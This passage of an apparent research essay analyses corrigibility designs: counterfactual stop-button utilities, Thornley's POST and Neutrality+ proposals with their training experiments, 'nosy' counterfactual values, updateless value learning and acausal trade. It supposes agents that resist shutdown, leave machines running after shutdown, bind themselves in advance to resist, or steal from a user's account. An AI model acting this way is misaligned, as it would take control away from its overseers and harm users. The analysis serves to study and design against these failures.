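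By the end of the exchange, the commenter had a cleaner version. The AI acts as though a random process, independent of its own behaviour, determines how strongly people want to shut it down at each moment. Its utility is B if that desire ever passes some threshold, and V otherwise. This AI sees no benefit in deceiving people about its aims. But the commenter noticed that it can lose a lot of money, because it will bet that people won't suddenly want to stop it when it starts to act frighteningly.

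The surveillance, the machines that carry on and the bad bets all follow from preferences that are coherent once outcomes include what would have happened if people had wanted something else. They are preferences that the designer didn't want. An AI that misbehaves because its training never met real human reactions has a different fault, since it may not have the intended utility function at all. (Another commenter asked whether V might have opinions about the worlds where f fails, which is the subject of the next section.)

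*Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, a later work by the same author, generalises the idea. It proposes rewarding an AI for a causal connection instead of for the outcomes it produces, so that people could control it in richer ways than stopping it or letting it continue.

### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Both of these designs use a utility function that gives the agent complete preferences. *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem* argues, much as Thornley's theorem did, that this can't produce the behaviour that designers want. An agent that won't pay to cause or prevent the pressing of its button, even when one of the two outcomes improves a little, must have a gap in its preferences. (The earlier designs get around this only by disregarding the worlds in which the agent's effort would make a difference.)

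Thornley's proposal from 2025 starts with the gap. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before the agent receives a signal to shut down. The proposal, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, has two conditions:

- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

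Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random. POST therefore belongs with the forms that leave something unscored, because it omits comparisons between different lengths. It doesn't exclude any world, since each length is used as f in turn.

Thornley argues that such an agent, if competent, never faces a choice between two definite lengths, so it need not choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it. An early shutdown might be 1 per cent likely if the agent resists and 99 per cent likely if it doesn't, but both options leave some chance of every length. The agent can have preferences between lotteries like these, and the theorem describes what those preferences must be.

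### From POST to Neutrality+

The first step extends POST from trajectories to lotteries. If an agent satisfies POST and some further conditions that Thornley expects competent agents to meet, it has preferences only between lotteries that give positive probability to the same set of trajectory lengths.

The second step adds the condition that an agent with no preference between several prospects won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. In Thornley's example, an ice cream shop picks each customer's flavour with a wheel, and a customer with no preference among the flavours won't pay the seller a dollar to bias it. Together, these conditions imply Neutrality: if one lottery is at least as good as another at every length, and better at some length, the agent chooses it, however likely each length is.

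Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips, and can resist shutdown at a cost of one paperclip:

| | Stopped after step 1 | Stopped after step 2 | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent allows it, because 1 paperclip is better than 0 and 3 are better than 2. Thornley argues that nearly all resistance has this structure, since resisting uses time or energy that the agent could have spent on its goals.

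Neutrality doesn't say what to do when one option is better at some lengths and worse at others. Neutrality+ fills this gap, and needs four more conditions:

- For each length l, the agent's preferences between lotteries over trajectories of that length satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so a utility function u_l represents them.
- A gain at one length equals a gain at another if the agent is indifferent between a fifty-fifty lottery over the two lengths that includes the first gain and one that includes the second. This puts all the u_l on a common scale.
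- The agent's preferences are transitive.
- Replacing part of a lottery with something the agent finds exactly as good, while keeping the probabilities of the lengths the same, leaves it indifferent.

The theorem concerns lotteries X and Y that give positive probability to the same finite set of lengths. It says that the agent chooses X over Y if

Σ E[u_l | length l, X] > Σ E[u_l | length l, Y],

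where each sum runs over those lengths.

The proof moves utility between lengths. Suppose X is worth 4 at the short length and 1 at the long one, and Y is worth 2 at each, so the sums are 5 and 4. Neutrality alone doesn't determine a preference between X and Y. Now take a lottery Z that makes both lengths equally likely and is worth 3.8 at the short length and 0.8 at the long one. The agent prefers X to Z by Neutrality. By the second condition, it is indifferent between Z and a lottery with 1.5 moved from the short length to the long one, which is worth 2.3 at each. The agent prefers that lottery to Y by Neutrality, so by transitivity it prefers X to Y.

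### How Neutrality+ differs from conditioning

An ordinary agent weights its expected result at each length by how likely that length is. The agent in Thornley's theorem uses fixed weights instead:

score(a) = Σ w_l × E[V | length l, a].

The designer sets the weights w_l by choosing the common scale. For example, if an extra dollar at one length counts as much as 50 cents at another, the agent behaves as if the first length were half as likely as the second. If all the weight were on a single length, the result would be the conditional form. Each term, like the conditional score, ignores how likely the agent's acts make that length.

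Spreading the weight over all lengths avoids some of the trouble with conditioning. Suppose an agent can earn either 1 dollar at the first step or 3 dollars at the second step if it is still running. If early and late shutdown each get a weight of 1, the options score 1 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits for the 3 dollars. If the designer instead gives early shutdown a weight of 0.9 and late shutdown a weight of 0.1, the scores are 1 and 0.3, so it takes the 1 dollar. An agent that conditioned on nobody ever stopping it would wait however likely people were to stop it first. The POST agent also doesn't need a false belief. It can know that its actions affect how long it runs, but it ignores that effect when it chooses.

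The agent still protects itself from damage, because length depends only on the shutdown signal. Suppose a rubbish-collecting robot will receive the signal at step 5 whatever it does. It can cross a busy road now, with an even chance of earning 4 or being wrecked and earning nothing, or wait for a gap in the traffic and earn 3. It waits, because crossing earns only 2 on average.

But the agent inherits the main faults of conditioning. Consider three lotteries:

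| | Stopped after step 1 | Stopped after step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 (probability 0.8) | 6 (probability 0.2) |
| Y | 1 (probability 0.2) | 5 (probability 0.8) |
| Z | never | 1 (probability 1) |

With equal weights, the agent prefers X to Y, by 7 to 6. Mixing each with Z by a fair coin flip lowers the average at the longer length to 1.1/0.6 ≈ 1.83 for X and 2.5/0.9 ≈ 2.78 for Y. The average at the shorter length is still 1, so the agent now prefers the mixture with Y. This violates independence, just as conditioning did.

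The same mechanism lets the agent manage the news. Suppose it has earned 2 dollars and is waiting for a coin toss. After a bad result, it will run to the last step and earn nothing more. After a good result, people will probably stop it early, but it will earn another 3 dollars if they don't. The probabilities are 0.5 for a bad result, 0.4 for a good result with an early stop, and 0.1 for a good result without one. The average at the longer length is then (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.6 = 2.5 dollars. If the agent could arrange beforehand for something to resist shutdown only after a good result, and this swapped the last two probabilities, that average would rise to (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5) / 0.9 ≈ 3.33 dollars, while the average at the shorter length would stay at 2 dollars. So the agent would make the arrangement if it cost less than about 42 cents.

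Thornley accepts this but expects it to be rare in practice. Once the agent knows the result of the toss, Neutrality again rules out giving up anything to resist, so the agent can manage the news only by binding itself in advance. Binding itself usually means giving something up, and the agent would choose the method that required the least, even if people could easily see it and stop the agent. Thornley gives a similar answer for cases where surviving an attempt at resistance would be evidence that the agent is powerful. Surviving after using very few resources would be even better evidence, so the agent would use very few, and the attempt would probably fail. These replies seem reasonable, but they depend on how much the agent would have to give up, which the theorem can't guarantee.

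The POST agent is incoherent under von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms because its preferences are incomplete by design and violate independence as a result. Its preferences are complete and transitive among lotteries that share the same lengths, so it is coherent under a weaker set of axioms. Thornley argues that an agent can avoid money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it, and he doesn't mind if some philosophers call this irrational.

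### Recklessness, training and lost performance

Some of the agent's behaviour is unwelcome even without any violation of an axiom. Suppose it manages a user's bank account and can earn 1 dollar by working or 2 by stealing. Honest work leaves a 1 per cent chance that people will stop it before the next step, and theft a 99 per cent chance. If it is still running, it earns another 100 dollars either way. The neutral agent steals, because 2 is better than 1 and 102 is better than 101. The expected balances are

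work: 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 101 = 100

steal: 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 102 = 3.

Thornley calls this a limited downside, because people can stop the agent and retrain it to count theft as bad at every length. Retraining works if it lowers the proceeds of theft from 2 to 0. This answer is good when people catch the mistake and it does little damage, but less good when the reckless act is itself the disaster.

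In 2025, Thornley, Alexander Roman and three colleagues tested a way to train simple agents to satisfy POST, and reported that it worked well. The agent plays a series of short games and gets less reward if it keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. It can't observe or remember which lengths it chose before, so it can't alternate between them and does best by choosing at random.

In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues applied this method to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. Thorstad describes their grid games, where the agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. They measured two things:

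Neutrality = −Σ P(length l) × log₂ P(length l)

Usefulness = Σ P(length l) × (coins expected at length l / most coins expected at length l)

With two possible game lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time has a Neutrality of 1, and one that chooses the longer game 99 per cent of the time has a Neutrality of about 0.08. Usefulness is 1 if the agent always collects the most coins possible for the length it chose. According to Thorstad, the trained agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

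He thinks the scores hide a large loss. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. If the short game has one coin to collect and the long game has two, an ordinary agent always presses and gets 2, while a neutral agent gets 1.5 on average. If the long game had 100 coins, the ordinary agent would get 100 and the neutral agent would average 50.5, but the neutral agent's Usefulness would still be 1. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense, which expected coins would capture better.

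Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a man who reasons that he will either go to jail for not paying his taxes or stay free, and that in both cases he would be richer if he hadn't paid. The man overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley considers a similar case, in which someone refuses to pay for protection because the payment is wasted whether or not vandals smash his windscreen. He answers that this man would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than save the money and have a broken one. A POST agent has no such preference between a long life and a short one, so it makes no mistake, given what it cares about.

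This answers the charge of bad reasoning, but Thorstad objects mainly to the preferences themselves. A longer life often gives an agent more time to do good, and a designer would usually like the agent to take that into account. However, an agent that values a longer life for this reason also has a reason to avoid shutdown, so POST can't remove the reason to avoid shutdown without also removing the value the agent places on having more time to do good. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without POST training, and on how often their work requires them to care how long they run.

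## When values have opinions about the excluded worlds

Even if a designer chooses f well and picks a suitable form for V_f, the agent may still work to change the excluded worlds because of V itself, as a commenter on *Stop button* objected. Suppose V penalises torture anywhere, "even in counterfactual worlds". V then ranks an f-world partly by what would have happened if f had been false. An agent that maximises V_f tries to bring about f-worlds that V ranks highly, so it also tries to improve the worlds that f should have excluded.

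### The objection and the reply

The objection came at the end of an exchange mostly about f. The commenter had asked whether the AI could think people were mistaken about whether it should stop. *Stop button*'s author replied that the AI could expect people to press the button by mistake, for instance by falling onto it, but could not expect them to be mistaken in wanting to press it. The commenter accepted this for the sake of argument, but objected that the design is progress only if an AI can identify the wish to press a button more reliably than other human wishes, which the commenter found plausible but unclear.

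The commenter then turned to V. People often assume that a utility function can care about only some counterfactual worlds. The commenter thought this assumption was reasonable but odd, and in tension with acausal bargaining and threats. In the last reply of the exchange, the author said that the results could get "pretty funky" if V contained counterfactuals that cancel out the f in V_f, but that the proposal imagines a V without them.

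It helps to work out what cancelling would involve. The design computes V_f while holding people's wish to press the button at "no". Suppose that V also depends on how things would go if people did want to press it. To work that out, the AI's model of the world has to set the same variable to "yes", which overrides the earlier setting. Let u be a score that depends only on what happens in the world at hand, and let V be u plus k times the value that u would have if somebody tried to press the button. Then

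V_f = u_f + k × u_s,

and the AI's whole utility function is

U = B_s + u_f + k × u_s.

The last term describes a world that f excludes, one in which people try to stop the AI. It can also conflict with B_s, the term that rewards the AI for shutting down in that world. Suppose shutting down on request is worth 1, but the AI could keep running and prevent torture, which is worth 5 units of u. With k = 0 it shuts down, since it gains 1 and loses nothing. With k = 1 it would also lose 5, so it resists. It shuts down only if k is below 0.2.

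The AI would also have a new reason to build machines that keep running after it shuts down. In the original design, it gained nothing from what its machines did after a request to stop. With k above 0, it can shut down, collect the reward for doing so, and leave the machines to raise u_s.

The condition in the author's reply is therefore right, but the design doesn't ensure that V meets it. *Stop button* introduces V as whichever unsafe utility function the designer originally had. If the design works only for some of these functions, someone has to inspect V first and perhaps change it.

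### How much an excluded world counts

The problem isn't peculiar to intervention. Let w be an f-world, and let w′ be its not-f counterpart, the world that would have come about if f had been false. Suppose V scores a world by what happens in it, plus k times the score of the same kinds of events in its counterpart:

V(w) = u(w) + k × u(w′).

Values with k = 0 are local, and values with any other k are nosy. If every excluded world gets a constant score c, and there is only one f-world to consider, the expected utility is

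EU = P(f) × u(w) + P(f) × k × u(w′) + (1 − P(f)) × c.

The f-world has a weight of P(f) and the excluded world has an effective weight of P(f) × k, so the two count equally when k = 1. Conditioning on f divides both weights by P(f), which leaves 1 and k. An agent that assigns no score outside f compares acts by the same two terms whenever the acts give f the same probability. If there are many f-worlds, an excluded world's weight is k times the combined probability of the f-worlds that have it as their counterpart. So the restriction removes the excluded worlds only if V is local.

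The probability of the excluded world does not appear in its weight. An excluded world that will almost certainly not come about can therefore count for a great deal. Suppose the son in the trustee example will enrol with probability 0.99, and that his mother thinks no child should go hungry in any possible world. Before anyone knows whether he will enrol, the trustee can stock a pantry at home. This lowers u by 1 if the boy enrols and raises it by 20 if he stays at home. With k = 0.5 for nosy values, four trustees would judge the pantry as follows:

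| Trustee's utility function | Weight on enrolling | Weight on staying at home | Value of the pantry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, unrestricted | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.79 |
| Local, restricted | 0.99 | 0 | −0.99 |
| Nosy, restricted | 0.99 | 0.495 | 8.91 |
| Nosy, unrestricted | 0.995 | 0.505 | 9.105 |

The trustee with nosy values and a restriction gives the stay-at-home world almost fifty times as much weight as a trustee with local values and no restriction does. If k were 1, the restriction wouldn't change how the trustee ranks acts, as long as the acts don't affect f. The restricted score would be P(f) × (u(w) + u(w′)), which is the unrestricted score, u(w) + u(w′), multiplied by P(f).

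Oddly, the nosy trustee still cares about the boy's hunger only in worlds where the boy enrols, as something that would have happened if the boy had stayed at home. Once a trustee who updates learns that the boy will stay at home, he may as well sell the food. He can foresee this, so he knows that stocking the pantry wouldn't have fed the boy, and he has no reason to stock it unless he can bind himself not to sell the food. An updateless trustee avoids this problem because he sticks to his original policy. Nosy values therefore matter most for updateless agents.

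### How one world's score can depend on another

All this assumes that V's score for one world can depend on what happens in another, even though V scores one world at a time. Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025), an essay on updateless decision theory, explains how this dependence can arise.

A utility function can compute a world's score from the propositions that are true in it. For example, it could count puppies by checking whether "there is a puppy here" is true at each place. (With infinitely many places, the sum may have no definite value, so the function would need a further rule.) But the propositions true in a world may include facts about what would have happened if things had been different. Demski calls these "windows to other worlds". The score of a function that uses them depends on other worlds, even though it is computed only from what is true in this one.

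This can cause trouble even for someone who doesn't believe that other possible worlds exist, and even if there is no real fact about what would have happened. A good proxy is enough, such as thinking through in detail how things would have gone, or running a detailed computer simulation of the other world. Mathematics is even harder to exclude. If mathematical statements are true or false, then they include a description of each of the other worlds, or a good enough approximation. For example, the Game of Life is a simple mathematical system whose patterns can grow and move. Someone who cares about those patterns in the abstract, as well as on a particular screen, already has nosy values in this sense.

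Most of these windows make no difference to what an agent does, because it can't influence arbitrary computations. They matter when the computation models the agent well enough that the agent's choice of policy determines the result. For instance, a description of the world where the boy stays at home has to include what the trustee does there. If the trustee can choose that, he can change what the window shows.

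If V depends on a simulation of the excluded worlds, an agent could raise its score by tampering with the simulation or preventing anyone from running it. If V uses mathematical facts instead, the agent can't tamper with them, but the designer may find it much harder to work out which facts V depends on.

An agent can also care about excluded worlds for purely practical reasons. In one of Demski's examples, a powerful being in one world simulates another and creates or destroys puppies depending on what it finds. An agent that values only the puppies in its own world then has a reason to behave well in the simulated world. The benefactor creates the same incentive by paying a student's fees only if she predicts that his trustee would have fed him at home. In these cases V can be local, and the agent's concern comes from its beliefs about how the f-world works.

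### Puppies and rainbows

*Geometric UDT* uses nosy values to raise a problem for value learning, in which an AI system starts out unsure what people want and learns it from evidence. An updateless agent doesn't discard possibilities based on evidence, so one might worry that it can't learn values.

Suppose the designers of a very capable AI have narrowed human values down to puppies or rainbows, with even odds. In rainbow-world, where humans value rainbows, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 and filling it with puppies is worth 0. In puppy-world, filling the universe with puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make, and rainbows are worth 0. The AI can tell which world it is in within three seconds of starting. Its utility function is

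U = [humans value puppies] × puppies + [humans value rainbows] × rainbows,

where each bracket is again 1 or 0. Each term is a restricted utility function that scores its excluded worlds at 0, and each one's excluded worlds are the other's f-worlds.

If both sets of values are local, the AI does best to make whatever humans turn out to value, with a score of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95. It still learns, because a policy can tell it to act on what it observes. Now suppose both are nosy with k = 1. If humans value rainbows, a rainbow made in puppy-world counts as much as one made in rainbow-world, and the same goes for puppies if humans value puppies. The four possible policies then score as follows:

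| Policy | Local values | Nosy values |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make puppies in rainbow-world and rainbows in puppy-world | 0 | 95 |
| Make puppies in puppy-world and rainbows in rainbow-world | 95 | 95 |

With nosy values, the best policy is to make rainbows whatever the AI learns about people. Getting human values right in both worlds scores no better than getting them wrong in both.

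The effective weights explain the change. In puppy-world, making rainbows loses 90 if the puppy values are the relevant ones and gains 100 × k if the rainbow values are. Both cases are equally likely, so making rainbows is better when k is above 0.9. This threshold depends on the relative stakes, and would be 0.1 if a universe of puppies were worth only 10. Even slightly nosy values can then stop an updateless agent from acting on what it learns. An AI that updated on seeing puppy-world would drop the rainbow values and make puppies.

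One set of nosy values can also override a set of local ones. If only the rainbow values are nosy, always making rainbows still scores 100 and following the evidence still scores 95, so the puppy values get nothing even in their own world.

People who have discussed the problem suggested that nosiness might be limited by behaving like a probability, so that values that put some of their concern on other worlds would have less left for their own. Suppose the rainbow values must split a fixed amount of concern evenly between the two worlds, while the puppy values care only about their own. Always making rainbows scores 50, and following the evidence scores 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 90 = 70, so the AI makes puppies in puppy-world. But if both sets of values split their concern evenly, every score in the right-hand column of the table is halved, and always making rainbows scores higher, at 50 to 47.5.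 Fixing the total amount of concern protects local values from nosy ones, but it doesn't restore learning if all the candidates are nosy.

### Are nosy values a mistake?

Some critics think nosy values are irrational. One imagined a man who thanks Zeus for telling him that cows have feelings, then adds that eating cows would have been wrong even if Zeus had told him they were unfeeling brutes. The critic saw no point in modelling such a person. A defender of nosy values replied that someone who looks at a mathematical universe where people have decided that torture is good might hope that a cosmic ray flips a bit in one of them and reverses that person's values. This hope doesn't look irrational.

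The critic then offered a sensible version of the man's remark. If a computer tells him that cows have feelings, he may conclude that eating them would be wrong even if a glitch had made the computer say the opposite. This involves only ordinary uncertainty about whether the actual world is one where cows have feelings, and the computer's message is evidence about that. He doesn't need to have preferences in one world about what happens in the other.

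The cases differ in whether the reason for a value still applies in the other world. If cows had no feelings, the usual reason for not eating them would be gone, so it is strange to want them spared there. But torture still hurts its victims in a world where people approve of it. Likewise, if puppies matter only because humans value them, there is nothing good about puppies in rainbow-world, and the puppy values should be local. It is natural for those values to be nosy if puppies are good in themselves.

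For a stop button, this favours the objection. Torture is bad whether or not anyone is trying to press the button, so if V counts it as bad where f holds, there is no obvious reason for V to leave it out where f fails. The same is true in the trustee case, since hunger is no better for a boy who has stayed at home.

The nosy attitude makes less sense for facts than for values. One sceptic described two envelopes, one containing 100 dollars and the other leading to a loss of 10,000. A long computation would reveal which is which. An updateless agent with time for the computation opens the envelope with the money. Without that time it opens neither, because choosing at random would lose 4,950 dollars on average. A nosy hypothesis here would be that the left envelope contains the money even in the world where the right one does, which contradicts itself. But a utility function can coherently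 express "I want paperclips to exist even in worlds where I wouldn't have wanted them."

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) had already argued for a more flexible kind of updateless agent. An AI that starts with a very wide range of hypotheses will include many senseless ones, which he thinks are hard to rule out without learning. This concern doesn't depend on nosy values making sense. Someone who thought they always do could even reject it, and regard the cases he describes as further counterfactual muggings in which the agent should pay.

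Others accept nosy values and conclude there is no problem to solve. A commenter on *Geometric UDT* argued that if neither set of values depends on which universe the AI is in, finding out is pointless, and the AI should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make. On this view, the policy looks wrong only because the example leaves out something real people want, which is to follow a good process for finding out what they value. A well-built AI would follow that process too.

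Demski agreed that the AI should make rainbows if "50 per cent puppies, 50 per cent rainbows" is the best description of what people want. But it might instead describe their uncertainty about their true values, and then the best outcome for them is whatever satisfies the true ones. The commenter replied that if both candidates are nosy, this distinction makes no difference. Breaking down the nosy scores by which values are the true ones shows what they disagree about:

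| Policy | True values are rainbows | True values are puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Make what humans don't value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make what humans value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

Always making rainbows has the highest average, but it is a catastrophe if humans really value puppies, and one that the AI could have avoided. Demski would give up 5 on average for a guarantee of at least 90. He compares this to a statistician who assumes that a population has some true frequency and looks for a method that works well whatever it is. The crux, as he sees it, is whether an agent should always maximise its explicit estimate of expected utility, or may instead choose what it knows to be better by its true values without knowing which those are. (He proposes to secure the guarantee by having the sets of values bargain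 with each other, which the next section explains.)

But in the example, the AI doesn't need to learn in order to provide this guarantee. Making what humans don't value would also provide it, and so would filling half of each universe with puppies and half with rainbows, if value is proportional to the amount made. The commenter therefore seems right that fully nosy values leave the AI no use for evidence about which values are true. Demski has a good reason to want a hedge, but that isn't a reason to want the AI to learn. In a draft included with one of his replies, he nearly granted the point, writing that the benefit of tying an AI's values to people's own relies on those values not being nosy.

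A third reaction is that nosy values may be reasonable but still cause problems when built into an AI. If a designer gives an updateless AI many candidate values that concern all worlds, each one influences what happens in the actual world, even when the evidence is clearly against it. The result is a mixture of what people want and what they might have wanted. This practical problem is the one that matters most to a designer of V_f, who hoped to keep the excluded worlds from influencing the agent at all.

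### A test for nosiness

Bradley and Stefánsson state a form of ethical actualism that amounts to locality. If w is the actual world and w₁, …, wₙ are the worlds that would have been actual on various suppositions, it requires that

u(w, w₁, …, wₙ) = u(w).

We can test V directly by comparing two cases in which the same f-world is actual and only what would have happened if f had been false differs. If V ever gives two such cases different scores, it is nosy.

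The test is also easy to misapply, because what would have happened can matter to someone with purely local values. Bradley and Stefánsson describe a diner who eats a very poor meal at one restaurant and hears that the meal at another was very good. She may feel worse for knowing it, but her regret happens in the actual world, so a full description of that world includes it. In another version, she hears that the second restaurant's hygiene was very poor. Both restaurants have the same owner, so the news is evidence about the food she has just eaten. Neither reaction shows that she cares about the meal she didn't have. For the test to be fair, the two cases must contain the same feelings and dangers.

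It may be impossible to vary a window by itself, especially if V relies on mathematics. A designer can instead offer the agent, before it learns whether f holds, a chance to prevent some harm in the excluded world in exchange for a loss in the f-world. The offer must not change the probability of f, and nothing in the f-world can react to what the agent would have done otherwise. An agent with local values will accept no loss, while one with nosy values of the form above will accept a loss of up to k times the harm, however likely f is. If the largest loss it will accept to prevent a harm of 20 units is 5 units, then k is 0.25.

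The formula with a single k doesn't fit all nosy values. In the hospital example, people prefer tossing a coin for the kidney to giving it directly to Bob. If it is equally good for Ann or Bob to get the kidney, then u(w) + k × u(w′) is the same whether or not Ann would have got it on tails. No value of k can produce the preference for the coin, because that preference depends on the combination of the two results. The direct test still detects the preference, because changing what would have happened on tails changes the score.

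### Removing it, and what removal costs

The simplest remedy is to rewrite V so that it counts only events at specified places and times in the world at hand. The designer must then decide what counts as an event. Suppose a computer in an f-world runs a detailed simulation of beings who can suffer in a world where f fails. Their suffering may matter because it is happening on that computer, whether or not the simulation also shows what would have happened elsewhere. Making the agent ignore all simulations would stop excluded worlds from affecting its values through them, but the agent would also ignore those beings.

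A narrower rule would build the reply in *Stop button* into the design by having the model keep f fixed whenever V depends on what would have happened. V can still penalize torture in counterfactual worlds, but only in those where nobody tries to press the button. The term k × u_s disappears, and the AI in the earlier example shuts down. This works if somebody has written V down and its counterfactuals are visible. If the AI has learned V from data, V may depend on the excluded worlds in a way that nobody has noticed.

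The designer can also keep the excluded world in V but replace its score, u(w′), with a fixed number, such as the score that world would have if the agent had never existed. No policy can then change that world's contribution to V, so the agent chooses as if its values were local.

For an AI that learns values, *Geometric UDT* considers giving every nosy hypothesis a probability of zero. A commenter suggested a smaller change, in which the AI prefers that its own output match the pattern it finds in the people it observes, instead of trying to make the output right across all worlds. In puppy-world it would then make puppies, to match the people there. This is close to making the values local by definition.

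Describing outcomes more finely does not help, although it is a common way to protect expected utility theory. Bradley and Stefánsson report that John Broome, for example, recommends distinguishing outcomes by any property that makes it rational to value them differently. "Bob gets the kidney fairly" and "Bob gets it unfairly" then become different outcomes, and the value of each no longer seems to depend on another world. But whether Bob got it fairly still depends on what would have happened on tails, so an agent that cares about fairness still has a reason to influence that. Stefánsson (2016) argues more generally in *Desirability of conditionals* that the desirability of a counterfactual can't be reduced to that of factual propositions. If he is right, translating nosy values into purely local ones will sometimes leave something out.

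Demski objects to the zero-probability remedy because human values may well be nosy, in which case an agent with local values doesn't have the values its designer wanted. If the mother's own values have k = 0.5, stocking the pantry is worth 0.5 × 20 − 1 = 9 to her in every world where her son enrols, but a trustee with local values won't do it. One of Demski's readers similarly objected to his name for local values, "nice neighbors", because such neighbours don't care if everyone around them is being tortured.

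It is hard to say how nosy people are. Sorensen's *Counterfactual Situations and Moral Worth* defends a moderate view of praise and blame, on which what a person would have done in other circumstances matters, but less than what the person actually does. This resembles a k between 0 and 1. But the view is about how to judge the actual person, and someone could accept it without minding what happens to anybody in a merely possible world. Similarly, the preference for tossing a coin to decide who gets the kidney may come from a wish to treat two actual patients fairly. Neither shows that people would give up much to prevent torture in a world that never comes about, which the objection to V_f needs if human values are to supply the V.

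How much is lost by removing worlds also depends on whether anyone else can look after them. In the worlds that *Stop button* excludes, people are trying to switch the AI off, and if they succeed they can deal with whatever it leaves undone. A designer might accept that loss, since a button is of little use if the AI keeps running whenever it thinks it could do some good. But the trustee's excluded worlds contain a boy with nothing to eat and, as far as the mother knows, nobody else to feed him.

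## Working out what the agent will trade acausally

Suppose a neighbour in the world where the boy stays at home would feed him if she expected the trustee, in the world where the boy enrols, to do something she values in return. A trustee who has local values and counts only the worlds where the boy enrols gains nothing from her help, so he will offer nothing for it. A trustee with nosy values does gain from it, and may agree to the trade. To predict an agent's trades, we therefore need to know which worlds still affect its utility after the restriction, and who controls those worlds.

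### Finding an exchange

The working has four steps:

1. List the worlds, or parts of worlds, that each party controls.
2. List the worlds each party values, and how much weight it gives them.
3. Find the default policy, which is what the parties do if they reach no agreement.
4. Look for changes to the default that make both parties better off by their own weights.

For a restricted utility function, the second step needs the effective weights from the last section.

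Suppose one party wants puppies and controls world P, which can make either 100 rainbows or 50 puppies. Another wants rainbows and controls world R, which can make either 50 rainbows or 100 puppies. Each world is bad at making what its own party wants. By default P makes puppies and R makes rainbows. The alternative is a swap, in which P makes rainbows and R makes puppies:

| | Nosy puppy party | Nosy rainbow party | Puppy party that counts only P | Rainbow party that counts only R |
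|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Swap | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The nosy parties here have k = 1, and both gain from the swap. If each party counted only its own world, the swap would leave each with nothing it values, and a smaller exchange wouldn't benefit them either. So an agent that values only the worlds it controls has nothing to gain from trade.

Parties that are only slightly nosy may not trade either. If both have the same k, each gets 100 × k from a full swap instead of 50, so they both gain only if k is above 0.5. If the puppy party has k₁ and the rainbow party k₂, they may do better with a partial exchange, in which P gives up a share x of its capacity and R a share y. The puppy party gains 100 × k₁ × y − 50x, and the rainbow party gains 100 × k₂ × x − 50y. There are shares that benefit both parties exactly when k₁ × k₂ is above 1/4. With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0.3,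 for example, a full swap would leave the rainbow party with 30. But if P gives up everything and R gives up 55 per cent, the puppy party gets 55 and the rainbow party gets 22.5 + 30 = 52.5. If k₂ is 0, no exchange works, however nosy the puppy party is, because the puppy party has nothing the rainbow party wants.

A restriction can make a nosy agent more willing to trade with unlikely worlds. Suppose R has a probability of one in a million. A puppy party with local values and no restriction would weight R by that probability, so 100 puppies there would be worth 0.0001 to it, and it would give up at most about two millionths of P's capacity to get them. The nosy party that counts only P weights R by k instead, so with k = 1 it would still give up all of P. The designer of a restricted utility function probably wanted the agent to be less willing to make such trades.

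Learning which world is actual also affects the two parties differently. Once the unrestricted party with local values learns that it is in P, it stops caring about R and stops trading, unless it is updateless or thinks that both worlds are real. The nosy party still cares about R after learning that it is in P, because what happens in R affects how highly it values P.

An agent that values only worlds it doesn't control is in the opposite position from one that values only the worlds it controls. If the puppy party controlled P but cared only about R, it would give up all of P for a single puppy in R, and without a partner it would get nothing it values. The updateless agent that counts only heads-worlds is in this position when the coin lands tails. AI systems rewarded only in worlds where people never read their answers may still have reason to trade with each other, since each system's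 answers can affect the worlds where the others are rewarded. Rubi and Johannes discuss this kind of interaction.

Even if an exchange would be worth having, whether the parties make it depends on the condition from the first section, p × (q − r) × b > c. For the full swap between parties with k = 1, b is 100 and c is 50, so p × (q − r) has to be above 0.5. If the partner certainly exists, and swaps with probability 0.9 if the agent does and 0.3 if it doesn't, p × (q − r) × b is 60 and the agent swaps. If the partner's chance of existing is only 0.8, p × (q − r) × b is 48 and the agent sticks to the default.

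### Choosing among exchanges

Parties that could gain from one exchange can usually gain from many others too, so they have to settle on the same one without talking. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) treats this as a bargaining problem. It assumes that the players know who the others are, what each can do and what each wants, and that they can make a binding agreement. If any player disagrees, everyone carries out a disagreement action, which is the default policy. Distant parties don't actually know this much about each other, but a solution from bargaining theory could still serve as a focal point, the option that each picks because it expects the others to pick it too.

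One well-known solution, from the mathematician John Nash, is to choose the deal with the largest product of gains over the default, among deals that leave nobody worse off. In the example, the swap gives both parties a gain of 50, for a product of 2,500. Suppose instead that R made only puppies, while P used a fifth of its capacity for puppies and the rest for rainbows. The puppy party would get 110 and the rainbow party 80, for gains of 60 and 30 and a product of 1,800. The choice doesn't depend on the units, which helps when the parties have no common scale for their values. If the puppy party counted in dozens, every product would be a twelfth as large, and the swap would still have the largest.

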